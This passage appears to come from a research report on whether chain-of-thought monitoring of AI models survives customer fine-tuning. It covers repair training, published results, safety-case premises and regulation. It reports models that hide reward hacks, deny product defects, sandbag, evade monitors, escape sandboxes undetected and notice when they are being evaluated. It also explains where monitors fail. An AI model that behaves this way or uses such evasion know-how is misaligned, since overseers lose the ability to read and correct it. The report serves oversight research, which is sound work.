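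The objective rewards mutual information, but that information may be about something other than cheating, so the repaired model still has to be tested on the misbehaviour that matters.

### How much the repair recovered

Anwar and colleagues began with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to hide its coding hacks under monitor pressure. They compared several kinds of further training:

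| Further training | Runs with hacks | Correct solutions | Monitor's recall on hacks | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Full objective | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Same objective without the limit on outputs | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward for longer CoTs | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

Even after the full repair, the monitor missed nearly two thirds of the remaining hacks. Undetected hacks fell from about 85 to about 17 in every 100 runs, mostly because the model hacked less. The repair had made the model more likely to write CoTs that the damaged version would also have followed with correct code. Longer CoTs don't explain the gain in recall, because rewarding length alone produced CoTs about as long but recall of only 3.9%. Removing the limit on outputs raised recall further, but produced five times as many false positives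 as the full objective and fewer than half as many correct solutions.

The repair worked better on the GPT-OSS-120B model that had learned about a monitor from documents. When a product had a defect, the share of responses denying it fell from 55.6% to 24.5% after 700 steps, and the monitor's recall on those denials rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. Undetected denials therefore fell from about 34% of responses about defective products to under 2%.

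For the GPT-OSS-120B model with compressed CoTs, the team measured recovery with the judged score for legibility and coverage. The repair regained 56.3% of the loss on GPQA-Diamond while keeping 80.2% of the token savings, but it regained only 42.4% of the loss on general knowledge and 23.6% on competition maths. Two other judge models found similar gains on GPQA-Diamond. A simple reward for longer CoTs was competitive here, so a deployer might not need the more complex objective to undo compression. Once the team allowed for length, the repair made no meaningful difference to CoT controllability, so the increase caused by compression apparently remained.

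The same training also helped models that nobody had deliberately damaged. On HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, it raised a monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) from 63.8% to 74.6% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and an activation probe's accuracy from 71.4% to 80.2%. A deployer may therefore be able to both repair the text and read the activations.

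### Training a model to say what influenced it

Other methods teach the model directly to disclose why it gave an answer. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) added cues to questions, such as a professor's supposed opinion. Another model then read the CoT and predicted what the answer would have been without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the tuned model rewrote its CoT to state the cue's influence. Training then favoured the rewritten version and discouraged the original.

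Training rank-32 adapters on GPT-OSS-120B raised a monitor's recall on one set of logic questions from 12% to 87%, with false positives below 3%. The gains extended to kinds of cue absent from training, and task accuracy usually changed by no more than one or two points. The method helped much less with cues that argued against an answer. Qwen3-235B's score (the geometric mean of recall and specificity) rose from 53% to 57% on those cues, but from 34% to 72% on cues in favour of an answer. When the changed questions were more general and not based on cues, prediction accuracy improved by only about two points.

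Hase and Potts provide a small version of this training that costs about $6.25 and takes two and a half hours. In a single run on GPT-OSS-20B, it raised the same score from 0.47 to 0.82.

Fu and colleagues tested three training methods on three models:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated CoTs that a copy of itself had written with extra guidance to explain the added information's role.
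- In self-distillation, the model wrote its own CoTs, and a copy with that guidance supplied the target probabilities for each token.
- In reinforcement learning, a judge rewarded agreement between what the CoT disclosed and what the model did.

They then tested each of the nine trained models with three monitors. The monitorability score based on the upper bound for causal recall rose in all 27 combinations, and the score based on the lower bound rose in 26. The 27 results are not independent, since each trained model appears three times. The gains ranged from almost nothing to 30.5 points out of 100, with the largest from reinforcement learning on Mistral Small.

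The reinforcement learning reward gave a run 4 points if the model did what the added information encouraged and its CoT said so, deducted 2 if the CoT and the behaviour disagreed, and gave nothing if neither showed any influence. On a sandbagging task, a model that openly decides to answer wrongly therefore scores higher than one that ignores the pressure and answers correctly. This reward is useful for studying disclosure, but a deployer that used it would need to check that misbehaviour hadn't become more common.

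Neither study started with a model that had learned to hide its reasoning, and Fu and colleagues did not test their models under instructions to hide it. Both studies show that training can improve disclosure, but they are weaker evidence that training can repair a model like the monitor-aware GPT-OSS-120B.

### Who would run a repair, and whether it would last

The bank has good reason to repair its own model and can easily afford a few dollars of training, but it first has to discover the damage. An installer could run the repair on top of a stranger's adapter, though discarding the adapter may be simpler. A host could repair every model that customers train on its service, but this would change a model the customer had paid to tune and might reduce its accuracy. Customers who wanted a less monitorable model could refuse the repair or take their weights elsewhere.

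Developers could also apply this training before release, so that customers start with a more monitorable model, but this would help only if the improvement survived the customers' own fine-tuning. Anwar and colleagues leave that question to further work, along with resistance to deliberate evasion. No published experiment appears to have tested whether the improvement survives.

Ordinary fine-tuning can remove refusals, so it might also undo a repair. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents a software library for finding and repairing safety damage in fine-tuned models, reviews one explanation for the lost refusals, in which safety training changes the weights mainly along a small set of directions and training for other tasks then overwrites those changes. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) found similar damage in a guard model, which screens text for harmful content. Fine-tuning it on harmless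 data raised the success rate of attacks from 9.2% to 17.1%.

Monitorability might not behave the same way, since fine-tuning for correct answers sometimes raises it. To find out, researchers could give a repaired model and an untouched original the same ordinary fine-tuning and measure the monitor's recall at regular intervals, holding the false-alarm rate fixed. They could include a run with a length penalty and another with a grader that reads the CoT. Until someone does this, a deployer that depends on a repair should apply it after all other training and test the model again whenever the weights change.

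## Observations of released models

An adapter that lowers a monitor's recall by ten points matters less if recall started at 95% than if it started at 60%. The starting point depends on the developer, and developers and outside testers published a good deal about it during 2026. Most of it concerns closed models that the bank can't fine-tune, but it shows how much margin a reasoning model may have before a customer fine-tunes it.

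### Control over the chain of thought

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, introduced CoT-Control, the test suite that METR later used on its adapters. Each of its roughly 13,000 tasks combines a problem from an existing benchmark, such as a science question or a software repair, with one instruction about the CoT. The 13 reasoning models OpenAI tested complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 2.7% of the time when the instruction applied to its CoT and 61.9% when it applied to its output, so it could evidently follow this sort of instruction outside its CoT. Models often remarked in the CoT that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it.

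OpenAI took this as a hopeful sign that models might be equally unable to hide their reasoning from a monitor. But it didn't know why control was so poor, or whether that would last. Larger models in two open-weight families had somewhat more control than smaller ones, and all had less when they reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning on maths cut the score of one 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to less than a tenth of what it had been. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their control slightly.

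GPT-5.2 had the top score in the survey, about six times GPT-5's. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, September 2026) reported that Astra controlled its CoT better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to write anything incriminating in it. For CoTs of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the essay *astra is hard to monitor* quotes figures of 1.7% for GPT-5.5, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. Comparing CoTs of similar length is sensible because long ones are harder to control, but the essay argues that this comparison still understates the change, since Astra can also get by with shorter CoTs.

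The rise has probably not been steady, given GPT-5.5's low score, although that score and GPT-5.2's come from different comparisons. The rise is also not confined to OpenAI. Cheng pointed out in October that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its CoT than any current model. Nobody had noticed when Google released it, because CoT-Control didn't exist yet.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra differ by about 45 points, while METR's adapters added about six. The two measurements aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a deployer's choice of base model can affect controllability far more than a small adapter does.

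### Reasoning that never reaches the text

The margin for monitoring a model can also shrink if the model needs less written reasoning to do a task. Testers measure how well a model reasons without a CoT by making it answer immediately and estimating its time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes about half the time.

凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives figures from the study UK AISI published on 2 December. Without writing any working, Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model reached only about 6 minutes. Both figures estimate the problems' difficulty, and they don't mean that Astra can do 40 minutes of any kind of work without writing out its reasoning.

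UK AISI estimated GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon at 30 minutes for the system card, but warned that Astra might have seen some of the test problems in training. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider set of tasks and put it between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly every task. The same researchers, using data up to April 2026, had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

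OpenAI offered a partial explanation in its November study of the model lifecycle, which connects reasoning without a CoT to perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a passage of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4. On average, it was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower number means better prediction.

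OpenAI found that models do more reasoning without a CoT when the base model, the version before any training to reason or follow instructions, has lower perplexity. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of this correlation. A plausible cause is that ordinary documents often give a result without the working, so a model that predicts the total at the bottom of an invoice has to do the addition inside its forward passes.

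If that is right, the problem will be hard to avoid, because pretraining is designed to lower perplexity. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their CoTs as they become more intelligent.

Some architectural changes have the same effect. Astra uses a little recurrent depth, running its internal state through some of the same layers more than once before it writes a token. This lets a model compute more steps in sequence without writing them down, although OpenAI believes the damage to monitorability was minimal in Astra's case.

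An adapter inherits whatever its base model can do without a written chain of thought. It also usually lowers perplexity on documents like the customer's and might extend the model's unwritten reasoning on them, but a correlation across different base models is weak evidence that it does.

### What the monitors caught

Besides measuring these proxies, a few teams have tested monitors directly on released models.

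In its early monitorability evaluations, METR gave an agent a main task, such as getting a password out of a smaller model, and a secret side task, such as installing a package with a known security flaw. METR told the monitor only about the main task, and set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 5% of runs with no side task. When GPT-5 completed its side task, monitors caught it 52% of the time on average from its actions and outputs alone, and 80% when they could also read its CoT.

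The CoT helped the monitors much less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They saw only summaries of its reasoning, and they already caught most of its runs without the summaries.

When monitors couldn't see the reasoning, agents that were more capable relative to the monitor evaded detection more often. In one run, o3-pro had to copy a set phrase into a file and disguised it as a candidate password. Every monitor gave that run a low suspicion score. In other runs, monitors identified strange behaviour but gave it an innocent explanation, which is the elicitation error that Anwar and colleagues expected to be common. METR used only six main tasks and nine side tasks. It also didn't try hard to get agents to conceal anything, so an agent that tried harder might evade detection more often.

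When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Mentioning a CoT monitor made it shorten its CoT, especially when it was misbehaving. Monitors that saw its actions as well as its CoT did much better. When OpenAI gave it a hidden maths problem that required written working, a monitor with the full record always found the working, though that monitor was told to look for irrelevant maths.

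OpenAI saw no steganographic reasoning and inferred that evasion may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs little reasoning. *astra is hard to monitor* objects that a CoT can help with a forbidden task without giving it away, by working through only the innocuous parts. Bürger and colleagues' study of thyroid diagnoses supports this objection, since the patient's sex influenced the answer through a CoT that never gave it as a reason. OpenAI's inference is safer for tasks where the incriminating part itself requires a lot of reasoning.

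UK AISI's sandbox test left the CoT out altogether. A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach. Researchers told models to break out of simulated ones while a monitor watched only their actions. 凤凰网科技 reports these results for the weakest sandbox, with runs where the model refused left out:

| Model | Escaped without raising an alarm |
|---|---|
| Earlier models | Below 15% |
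| Claude Mythos 5.2 (pre-release version, safeguards off) | 45% |
| A newer model, code-named DERWENT | 32% |

Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. The 45% rate of undetected escapes applies only to the other 36%, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The 16% figure describes the model as tested, but 45% may be the better guide for a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning can remove refusals. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

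This test is useful for measuring how well a deployer could still monitor a model from its actions if an adapter had made its CoT unreliable. It can't show whether CoT monitoring is failing, because the monitor was never given a CoT.

In a separate test, UK AISI told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The Institute has no figures for how often models do such things without being told to. Taylor and colleagues write that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

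Models may also behave differently in tests than in deployment. In one pre-release evaluation, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its CoT that the evaluator was reading it. If a model reasons more carefully when it believes it is being observed, its test scores could be too high or too low, depending on whether the extra care makes it more or less candid.

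### Why Astra became harder to monitor

Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 position paper, was working at OpenAI when it released Astra. He attributed the loss of monitorability to a jump in intelligence and ruled out direct pressure on the CoT and architectural changes. *astra is hard to monitor* argues that capability probably doesn't explain all of it, because the drop was larger than earlier trends suggested and was concentrated in tests where the model might have a reason to hide something, such as those involving destructive actions or health questions. The essay also suggests that the pretraining data may have contributed, since it may now contain many descriptions of AI companies monitoring CoTs. Haskins and colleagues produced concealment with documents of that kind, though at a much higher concentration.

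Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this from the published scores, because Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol differ in too many ways. The role of reinforcement learning is just as unclear. It made the small OLMo model much less controllable, but according to OpenAI's November study it can also raise controllability. Both may be true, since training a small model on maths differs greatly from the long and varied training of a flagship model.

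Controlled experiments are better than observations of released models at finding causes. Google, for instance, could compare its results with a similar run that had no penalty on the CoT. But experimenters usually had to plant the loophole or write the documents, and they worked mostly with small models, so we can't tell from their results how often the same thing happens in ordinary use. Scores from released models reflect everything a developer did to a full-sized model, including pressures nobody thought to test. A customer's fine-tuning data is likely to contain a few such pressures too.

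### What open-weight developers disclose

The bank will probably start from an open-weight model, so it would like to know whether the developer has already trained the CoT to please a grader. The developers' own accounts of models from 2025 answer this only in part:

| Model | Training that shaped the CoT | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Examples filtered for readability, a reward for consistent language, and a harmlessness grader that read the CoT | Whether an AI judge that assessed training examples also read their CoTs |
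| Qwen3 | Examples filtered to remove guesswork, incomprehensible text and reasoning at odds with the answer | Whether later preference training graded the CoT |
| MiniMax-M1 | Heavy training of the CoT against a reward model | Most details of the initial examples |
| GLM-4.5 | Separate models for reasoning, chat and agent work, combined into one by distillation | What pressure the CoT came under at each stage |
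| Kimi K2 | A harsh length penalty that left a paragraph of reasoning at most | Whether the final grader read the CoT |

DeepSeek deliberately applied monitor pressure to R1 through its harmlessness grader, and thousands of people could then build on the model. The pressure may have done no harm. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the CoTs of some released models. It found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI could look for damage because it had the training records and its own evaluations. A customer who downloads R1 has neither the training records nor a version from before DeepSeek used the grader.

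Qwen3's filter could also matter because a model may learn to guess without admitting it if developers remove training examples in which it admits to guessing. Much of the evidence on fine-tuning comes from Qwen3-8B, including METR's adapters, Lewis-Lim and colleagues' tests of length penalties, and Twist and colleagues' counts of empty CoTs. These studies measure what fine-tuning changed, so they would miss anything that Qwen's own training had already removed.

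GLM-4.5's developer trained the reasoning and agent abilities in separate models, so its CoTs on science questions may be a poor guide to its CoTs when it edits files. A bank that planned to deploy an agent would need to test it on agent tasks. The newer models that customers now rent, such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, may have been trained quite differently, so their predecessors' training histories are not reliable evidence about them.

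The readability filters address a real problem, since models can produce CoTs that are hard to read. DeepSeek took R1's first reasoning examples from an earlier model, R1-Zero, and had to clean them up to make them easy to read. Researchers have also found passages of gibberish in the CoTs of GPT-5, a closed model, but without a rate, such reports show only that this happens. Making a CoT readable doesn't necessarily make it monitorable, as the loophole experiments by Anwar and colleagues showed.

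### Adapters in circulation

Nobody appears to have published an audit of the CoTs of fine-tuned models that people share or deploy. The evidence about adapters comes from ones that researchers trained themselves. An audit would bear more directly on whether monitorability survives third-party fine-tuning than anything discussed so far, because the experiments show which kinds of training do damage but not how common those kinds are. If most published adapters for Qwen3-8B were trained on answers alone, a large share of them may produce empty CoTs, as the adapters that Twist and colleagues tested did. The problem could be rare if most were trained with masking or on data that included CoTs.

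The easiest audit would count missing, empty and unfinished CoTs. A hosting provider could do this across all its customers' models and publish the totals without revealing anyone's weights or data.

Measuring a monitor's recall would take more work. Suppose an auditor wanted 200 misbehaving runs from each of 100 popular adapters for Qwen3-8B. If one run in five involved misbehaviour, the auditor would need 100,000 runs, or about 440 million tokens at the roughly 4,400 tokens that Qwen3-8B writes for an average maths problem. Generating them would cost about $5,300 even at the $12.15 per million tokens that Thinking Machines Lab charges for text from GLM-5.3, a model nearly a hundred times larger. Running the monitor and labelling the misbehaviour would cost extra. Finding suitable tasks would probably be the hardest part, because an adapter that classifies headlines and one that writes code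 misbehave in different ways, if at all.

Published adapters are also a skewed sample, since companies like the bank rarely share theirs. But an audit's results would be easier to explain than Astra's decline, because the auditor could run the original Qwen3-8B on the same tasks, and the adapter would be the only difference between the two models. It would be harder to work out what in the training had caused any damage, because the auditor would often have little more than the uploader's description.

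## What a safety case can claim about a fine-tuned model

Suppose the bank's board asks why it should trust a fine-tuned agent with payment software. The bank can show the board test scores and a working monitor, but it still needs to argue from these that the agent is safe enough to use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) stress in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case is about a particular system in a particular setting. Fine-tuning changes the system and often the setting too, so the developer's safety case doesn't automatically apply to the tuned model. Parts of it may still hold, and knowing which would save the bank a good deal of testing.

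### The argument as four premises

Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, proposes a case in two parts. The developer first shows that the model can't cause a given catastrophe without writing out its reasoning. It then shows that a monitor would catch any written reasoning that could lead to the catastrophe. The worked example is a model that tries to copy itself off its developer's servers. As numbered premises, the argument runs:

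1. Without its CoT, the model can't cause the harm.
2. If the model uses its CoT to work towards the harm, a reader of the text can tell.
3. The monitor flags that text, with few enough false alarms to be usable.
4. A person or an automatic block acts on the flag before the harm happens.

Schulz focuses on the first two and leaves the third to existing methods for evaluating monitors. The fourth is implicit in any plan that relies on monitoring to stop a model.

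The argument doesn't require the chain of thought to be faithful, but it covers only one harm at a time. Schulz adds that any route to catastrophe that doesn't require readable reasoning needs a separate safety case.

Premise 1 was false for the bank's refund agent even before fine-tuning. Schulz had in mind harms such as building a bioweapon, which take many difficult steps, but deciding to add a special case takes almost none. The bank therefore can't argue that the model would have to reveal such a harm in its chain of thought. It can only report what share of known cheating the monitor caught in tests. That share depends on the model's habit of thinking aloud, which fine-tuning can change.

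Schulz also distinguishes two ways of using a monitor in a safety case. In a control case, the monitor watches the model in use and stops it when necessary. In a trustworthiness case, testers try to provoke bad behaviour before deployment, read the CoTs for bad intentions and find none. This case is easier to support because the monitor has to work only during the tests. But fine-tuning damages it more, because the testers studied the inclinations of a model that the deployer is no longer using. In a control case, the monitor and the means of stopping the model remain in place, although the bank has to check that the monitor still works.

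### Which premises an adapter can break

| Premise | After fine-tuning | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The model needs its CoT | Probably stands for long, difficult harms. Often false from the start for short ones | Success at the harmful task when the model can't write any working |
| 2. The text shows the reasoning | Can break, mostly through omission | Missing CoTs, and runs where the tester knows what influenced the model |
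| 3. The monitor flags it | Can break even if premise 2 holds | Recall on labelled misbehaviour at a fixed false-alarm rate |
| 4. Something stops the harm | Mostly stands, but the warning may come later | Time between the flag and the harmful act |

Premise 1 is the most likely to hold after fine-tuning, because an adapter adds no layers and so doesn't change how many serial steps the model can take without writing them down. Fine-tuning can still teach the model new facts, or train it to do in one forward pass what it used to write down. Training on payment records is unlikely to help a model build a weapon, but training on records of computer intrusions might well bring it closer to carrying out an intrusion.

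To test the premise, Schulz would run the usual tests of dangerous capabilities while preventing the model from using a CoT. A tester who only empties the reasoning block may overestimate what the model can do without written reasoning, because the model can use its answer as scratch paper. Fine-tuning makes this mistake more likely, since the chemistry adapters that Twist and colleagues trained often produced empty CoTs but still gave explanations in their answers. Underestimating the model, for instance because it underperforms on purpose, is more dangerous because it leads to false assurance. A tuned model with a true success rate of about 3% could also fail 100 independent attempts in a row by chance, and that rate is far too high when success means a catastrophe.

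Premise 2 is harder to support. Schulz favours tests that give the model increasing help with hiding its reasoning, to find out how much it needs. For a control case, the tester has to allow every kind of help that a prompt could contain, because a widely used model will sooner or later read about ways to evade monitors, perhaps in research papers. Enough reinforcement learning against a monitor does produce evasion, so for further training the developer has to argue instead that evasion takes more pressure than its model ever experienced. Schulz considers a rigorous comparison of these two levels of pressure an open problem.

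Third-party fine-tuning makes the comparison even harder. A developer can search its own training records for a grader that read the CoT, but not the records of a run a customer hasn't done yet. Its argument about training pressure therefore holds, at best, for the weights it released.

The bank can run one fairly cheap test of whether its model has drifted into a private shorthand. Schulz suggests training the model without a paraphraser, then having another model paraphrase each CoT during use. If accuracy holds up, the original wording probably wasn't carrying hidden information. The test doesn't detect reasons that the model leaves out, and omission was the more common problem in the fine-tuning experiments.

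An adapter can also break premise 3 alone, by giving the model a style that its monitor misreads. The deployer may be able to fix this by choosing a better monitor or resetting the threshold, without changing the model. Premise 4 depends on the deployer's own systems, which an adapter can't alter. But Haskins and colleagues found that fine-tuning can remove a model's early remarks about what it plans to do. Without them, an automatic block might still act in time, but a person who reviews flags every morning would not.

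### What the developer's own case covers

OpenAI has made monitorability a formal part of its safety arguments. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a goal, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict with the rigour of aviation or nuclear engineering. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted against its developer's intentions.

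By November, OpenAI was calling monitorability "a core pillar" of these safety cases. The term covers monitors that use a model's actions or activations as well as its CoT, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had so far relied partly on the CoT. That reliance is awkward because OpenAI expects its CoTs to become less useful to monitors as its models improve.

OpenAI supports the pillar in two ways. It undertook to report CoT controllability alongside monitorability in its system cards, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, and it has a standing commitment not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the CoTs of its frontier reasoning models. It has broken the second commitment by accident. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of that accident and notes that Anthropic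 has also graded CoTs by mistake. A developer's claim about its training is more credible when an outside organisation has examined the reasoning behind it, but a bank that grades CoTs by mistake has no such reviewer.

None of this covers what a customer does afterwards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its duties under EU and Californian law, applies to covered models that OpenAI itself has deployed. It doesn't seem to apply to a GPT-OSS model that the bank has tuned and deployed.

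The gap is small for OpenAI's flagship models, which customers mostly can't fine-tune. It is much larger for open-weight models, whose original safety case may be minimal or missing. *Open Weight Training Practices and Implications for CoT* found that many open-weight developers don't state how much pressure they put on the CoT. So the developers that publish the most about monitorability tend to be those whose models outsiders can't fine-tune.

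### Could developers test for fine-tuning in advance?

A developer could try to account for its customers' changes to a model before releasing it. UK AISI recommends this for dangerous capabilities. It points out that auditors who can only send prompts and read outputs can't assess what someone might do by modifying an open-weight model, and it advises testing the worst case under adversarial fine-tuning.

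OpenAI ran such tests before releasing GPT-OSS in August 2025. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, describes them as tests of dangerous capabilities through malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI trained the models to maximize their capabilities in biology and cybersecurity. The tests measured how much harm a modified GPT-OSS could do, so they don't show how much of that harm a CoT monitor would catch.

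A worst-case test would be less useful for monitorability than for capability. It can reassure people about capability, because the model may turn out not to be very dangerous even after determined training. But determined training against a monitor has already produced models that the monitor can't catch, so a worst-case test of monitorability would probably produce one too.

Testing ordinary fine-tuning would be more informative. A developer could fine-tune its model in the ways customers commonly do, such as training on bare answers, penalising length and using a grader that reads the whole transcript. It could then publish the monitor's recall before and after each. The training would cost very little compared with the release. Customers' data will differ from the developer's, so the bank would still need to run its own tests, but it would know which recipes to avoid on that model.

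### The bank's case

The bank holds almost all the evidence about its own fine-tuning. It has the training data, the rewards and both versions of the weights, so it can find out whether a grader read the CoT and can run the same monitor on both models. It doesn't know what the developer did earlier. This matters less for a harm that the bank can test directly, because the board needs to know how well the monitor works on the tuned model. Comparing that model with the original helps the bank find the cause of a problem, but the safety case doesn't need the comparison.

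Suppose the bank builds repair tasks in which it can count the cheats independently, and its monitor catches 160 of 200 at the false-alarm rate the bank has chosen. The estimated recall is 80%, but allowing for sampling error, the bank can claim about 74%. If the agent cheats in 2% of its repairs, a monitor with 74% recall would miss cheats in roughly 0.5% of all repairs, or about 50 in every 10,000. This estimate is more useful to the board than a statement that the model's CoT is monitorable, because the board can discuss whether it could tolerate 50 bad repairs, what each would cost, and whether another check would find them.

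The figure applies only to the set of weights, monitor, reasoning setting and kind of cheating tested, and the 2% may be different in real use. The bank should write these conditions into the safety case and treat the claim as lapsed when any of them changes.

The developer's published scores for monitorability and controllability no longer apply to the fine-tuned model, and neither does any promise about how the developer trained the CoT. The developer's evidence that the model can't help to build a weapon probably still holds after training on payment records, but its evidence that the model would refuse to help may not, because fine-tuning removes refusals so easily. For everyday harms such as a faked repair, the bank is unlikely to lose much evidence, because a developer's case about catastrophes probably never covered them.

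### The host's case

A host holds the tuned weights and the usage logs, but it doesn't reliably know why the customer chose those data and rewards. If the customer was merely careless, the host can make much the same argument as the bank, using its own tests. That argument is harder to make if the customer wants to evade the monitor. Schulz's argument for premise 2 needs some assurance that the model hasn't been under enough pressure to learn evasion, but the customer decided how much pressure to apply. The customer may also have planted a trigger, which the host's recall test would miss. So the host can claim that its CoT monitor catches a measured share of misuse by customers who weren't trying to defeat it. For customers who were, its safety case has to depend on the requests it receives, the outputs it returns and the actions it can see.

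Almost nothing in the developer's safety case covers this arrangement. The developer tested a model that the host no longer serves to this customer, and the customer's fine-tuning may have removed both the refusals and the readable reasoning. The host would have to make a separate case for each customer's model and revise it whenever the customer fine-tuned the model again.

### The installer's case

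The deployer that installs a stranger's adapter is in the weakest position, because whoever trained the adapter holds the evidence. The deployer can measure the combined model as the bank does, but it can't search the training records for a grading mistake or rule out a trigger. It can therefore safely claim premises 2 and 3 only for inputs like the ones it tested, which does little to address concerns about unusual inputs.

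The developer's safety case covers the installer no better than it covers the bank, and the uploader has probably not written one. A sensible installer would build a safety case that holds even if the CoT reveals nothing, and treat anything the monitor catches as extra protection. It could instead train its own adapter, which often costs only a few dollars and would put it in the bank's position. The main obstacle is data, and a lack of data may be why it wanted the stranger's adapter.

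### What governments ask for

In *Loss of Oversight* (UK AISI, May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues draw on interviews with 25 experts to assess how people may lose the ability to audit, monitor and investigate AI systems, and identify more than twenty ways this could happen. Taylor's summary of the report lists four main recommendations, mostly for developers, two of which are directly relevant to fine-tuning.

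The first is that a developer should state which properties of its model a safety claim relies on, keep measuring them and forecast whether they will last, "so that safety arguments do not silently expire". Fine-tuning can easily cause this, because it changes the model but not the safety case. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of these properties. A customer who has measured only accuracy is even less likely to notice.

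Another of the report's recommendations is that developers should keep their most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, so they can serve as independent checks. The report counts a check as independent if it is unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the sources the developer trains on. By that standard, a bank that trains on one CoT monitor's verdicts can't use a second CoT monitor as its independent check. The remaining recommendations are to combine several existing oversight methods and to fund research into new ones.

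Customers are free to ignore these recommendations, but the EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, and someone who modifies a model can count as a provider. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the modifier can't know or estimate that amount, the threshold is instead a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original is a model with systemic risk. The Commission describes the criterion as indicative.

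METR trained its adapter for GPT-OSS-120B on at most 300,000 tokens, and the model uses about 5 billion of its parameters for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, which gives

6 × 5,000,000,000 × 300,000 = 9 × 10¹⁵ operations.

The lower of the two fixed thresholds is about 3.3 × 10²², or 3.7 million times as much. A customer would have to train this model on about 1.1 trillion tokens to reach it, which would cost about $820,000 at Thinking Machines Lab's price. Every fine-tuning run in the monitorability experiments probably falls far below the threshold.

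The threshold is meant to keep small firms from taking on a model developer's paperwork every time they adapt a model, not to test monitorability. That is a reasonable aim, but the threshold leaves a gap because the customer who changed the weights doesn't become the model's provider, and the provider didn't make the change. Lowering the threshold would close the gap clumsily, since it would also apply to thousands of harmless headline classifiers. A narrower rule could apply only to people who rely on a CoT monitor to justify a high-stakes use, and require them to test the model they actually deploy.

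Some are also pressing for firmer rules. O'Keefe and Winter (2026), writing after a year in which agents from several leading companies broke into outside systems, argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI that people can't monitor undermines accountability. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants developers to show that their safeguards are adequate at each new capability threshold, starting with how well people can monitor the model. It hasn't settled where the thresholds lie or what would count as passing. One proposed measure is perplexity, which a small adapter would hardly change on general text. Such a check would apply to the developer's next model but not to the bank's modified copy of the current one.

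### Testing every fine-tune again

Retesting is the most direct way to restore premises 2 and 3. Counting missing or empty CoTs costs almost nothing. Measuring recall costs more, but if one run in five contains misbehaviour, the bank can collect 200 cases from about 1,000 runs. Generating those runs would cost about $53 at GLM-5.3's price.

Labour costs much more, because someone has to decide, without relying on the CoT, which runs contain misbehaviour. At five minutes each, 1,000 runs would take a person 83 hours, or about two working weeks. The bank can avoid most of this work by building tasks with a known loophole and a program that detects its use, but it may then learn little about other loopholes.

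A team that retrains its model every week may not have two weeks to test each version. It could run the quick checks every time and save the full test for changes in the training method, or for agents that can do serious damage. This would miss some gradual losses of monitorability. No amount of retesting solves the problem of triggers, or of models that reason differently when they suspect a test.

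### Limiting what graders can read

The bank can remove the CoT from the grader's input by changing a line or two of its training script. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed a similar norm, under which developers should, other things being equal, prefer not to train CoTs to "look nice".

Keeping CoT monitors out of the reward has drawbacks. As Schulz notes, including one can improve task performance and suppress some unwanted behaviour, and a company may have legal reasons to want no incriminating text in its records. The larger objection is that the rule covers only part of the problem, because training pressure on the answers can still spread to the CoT, and supervised fine-tuning can damage the CoT without any grader.

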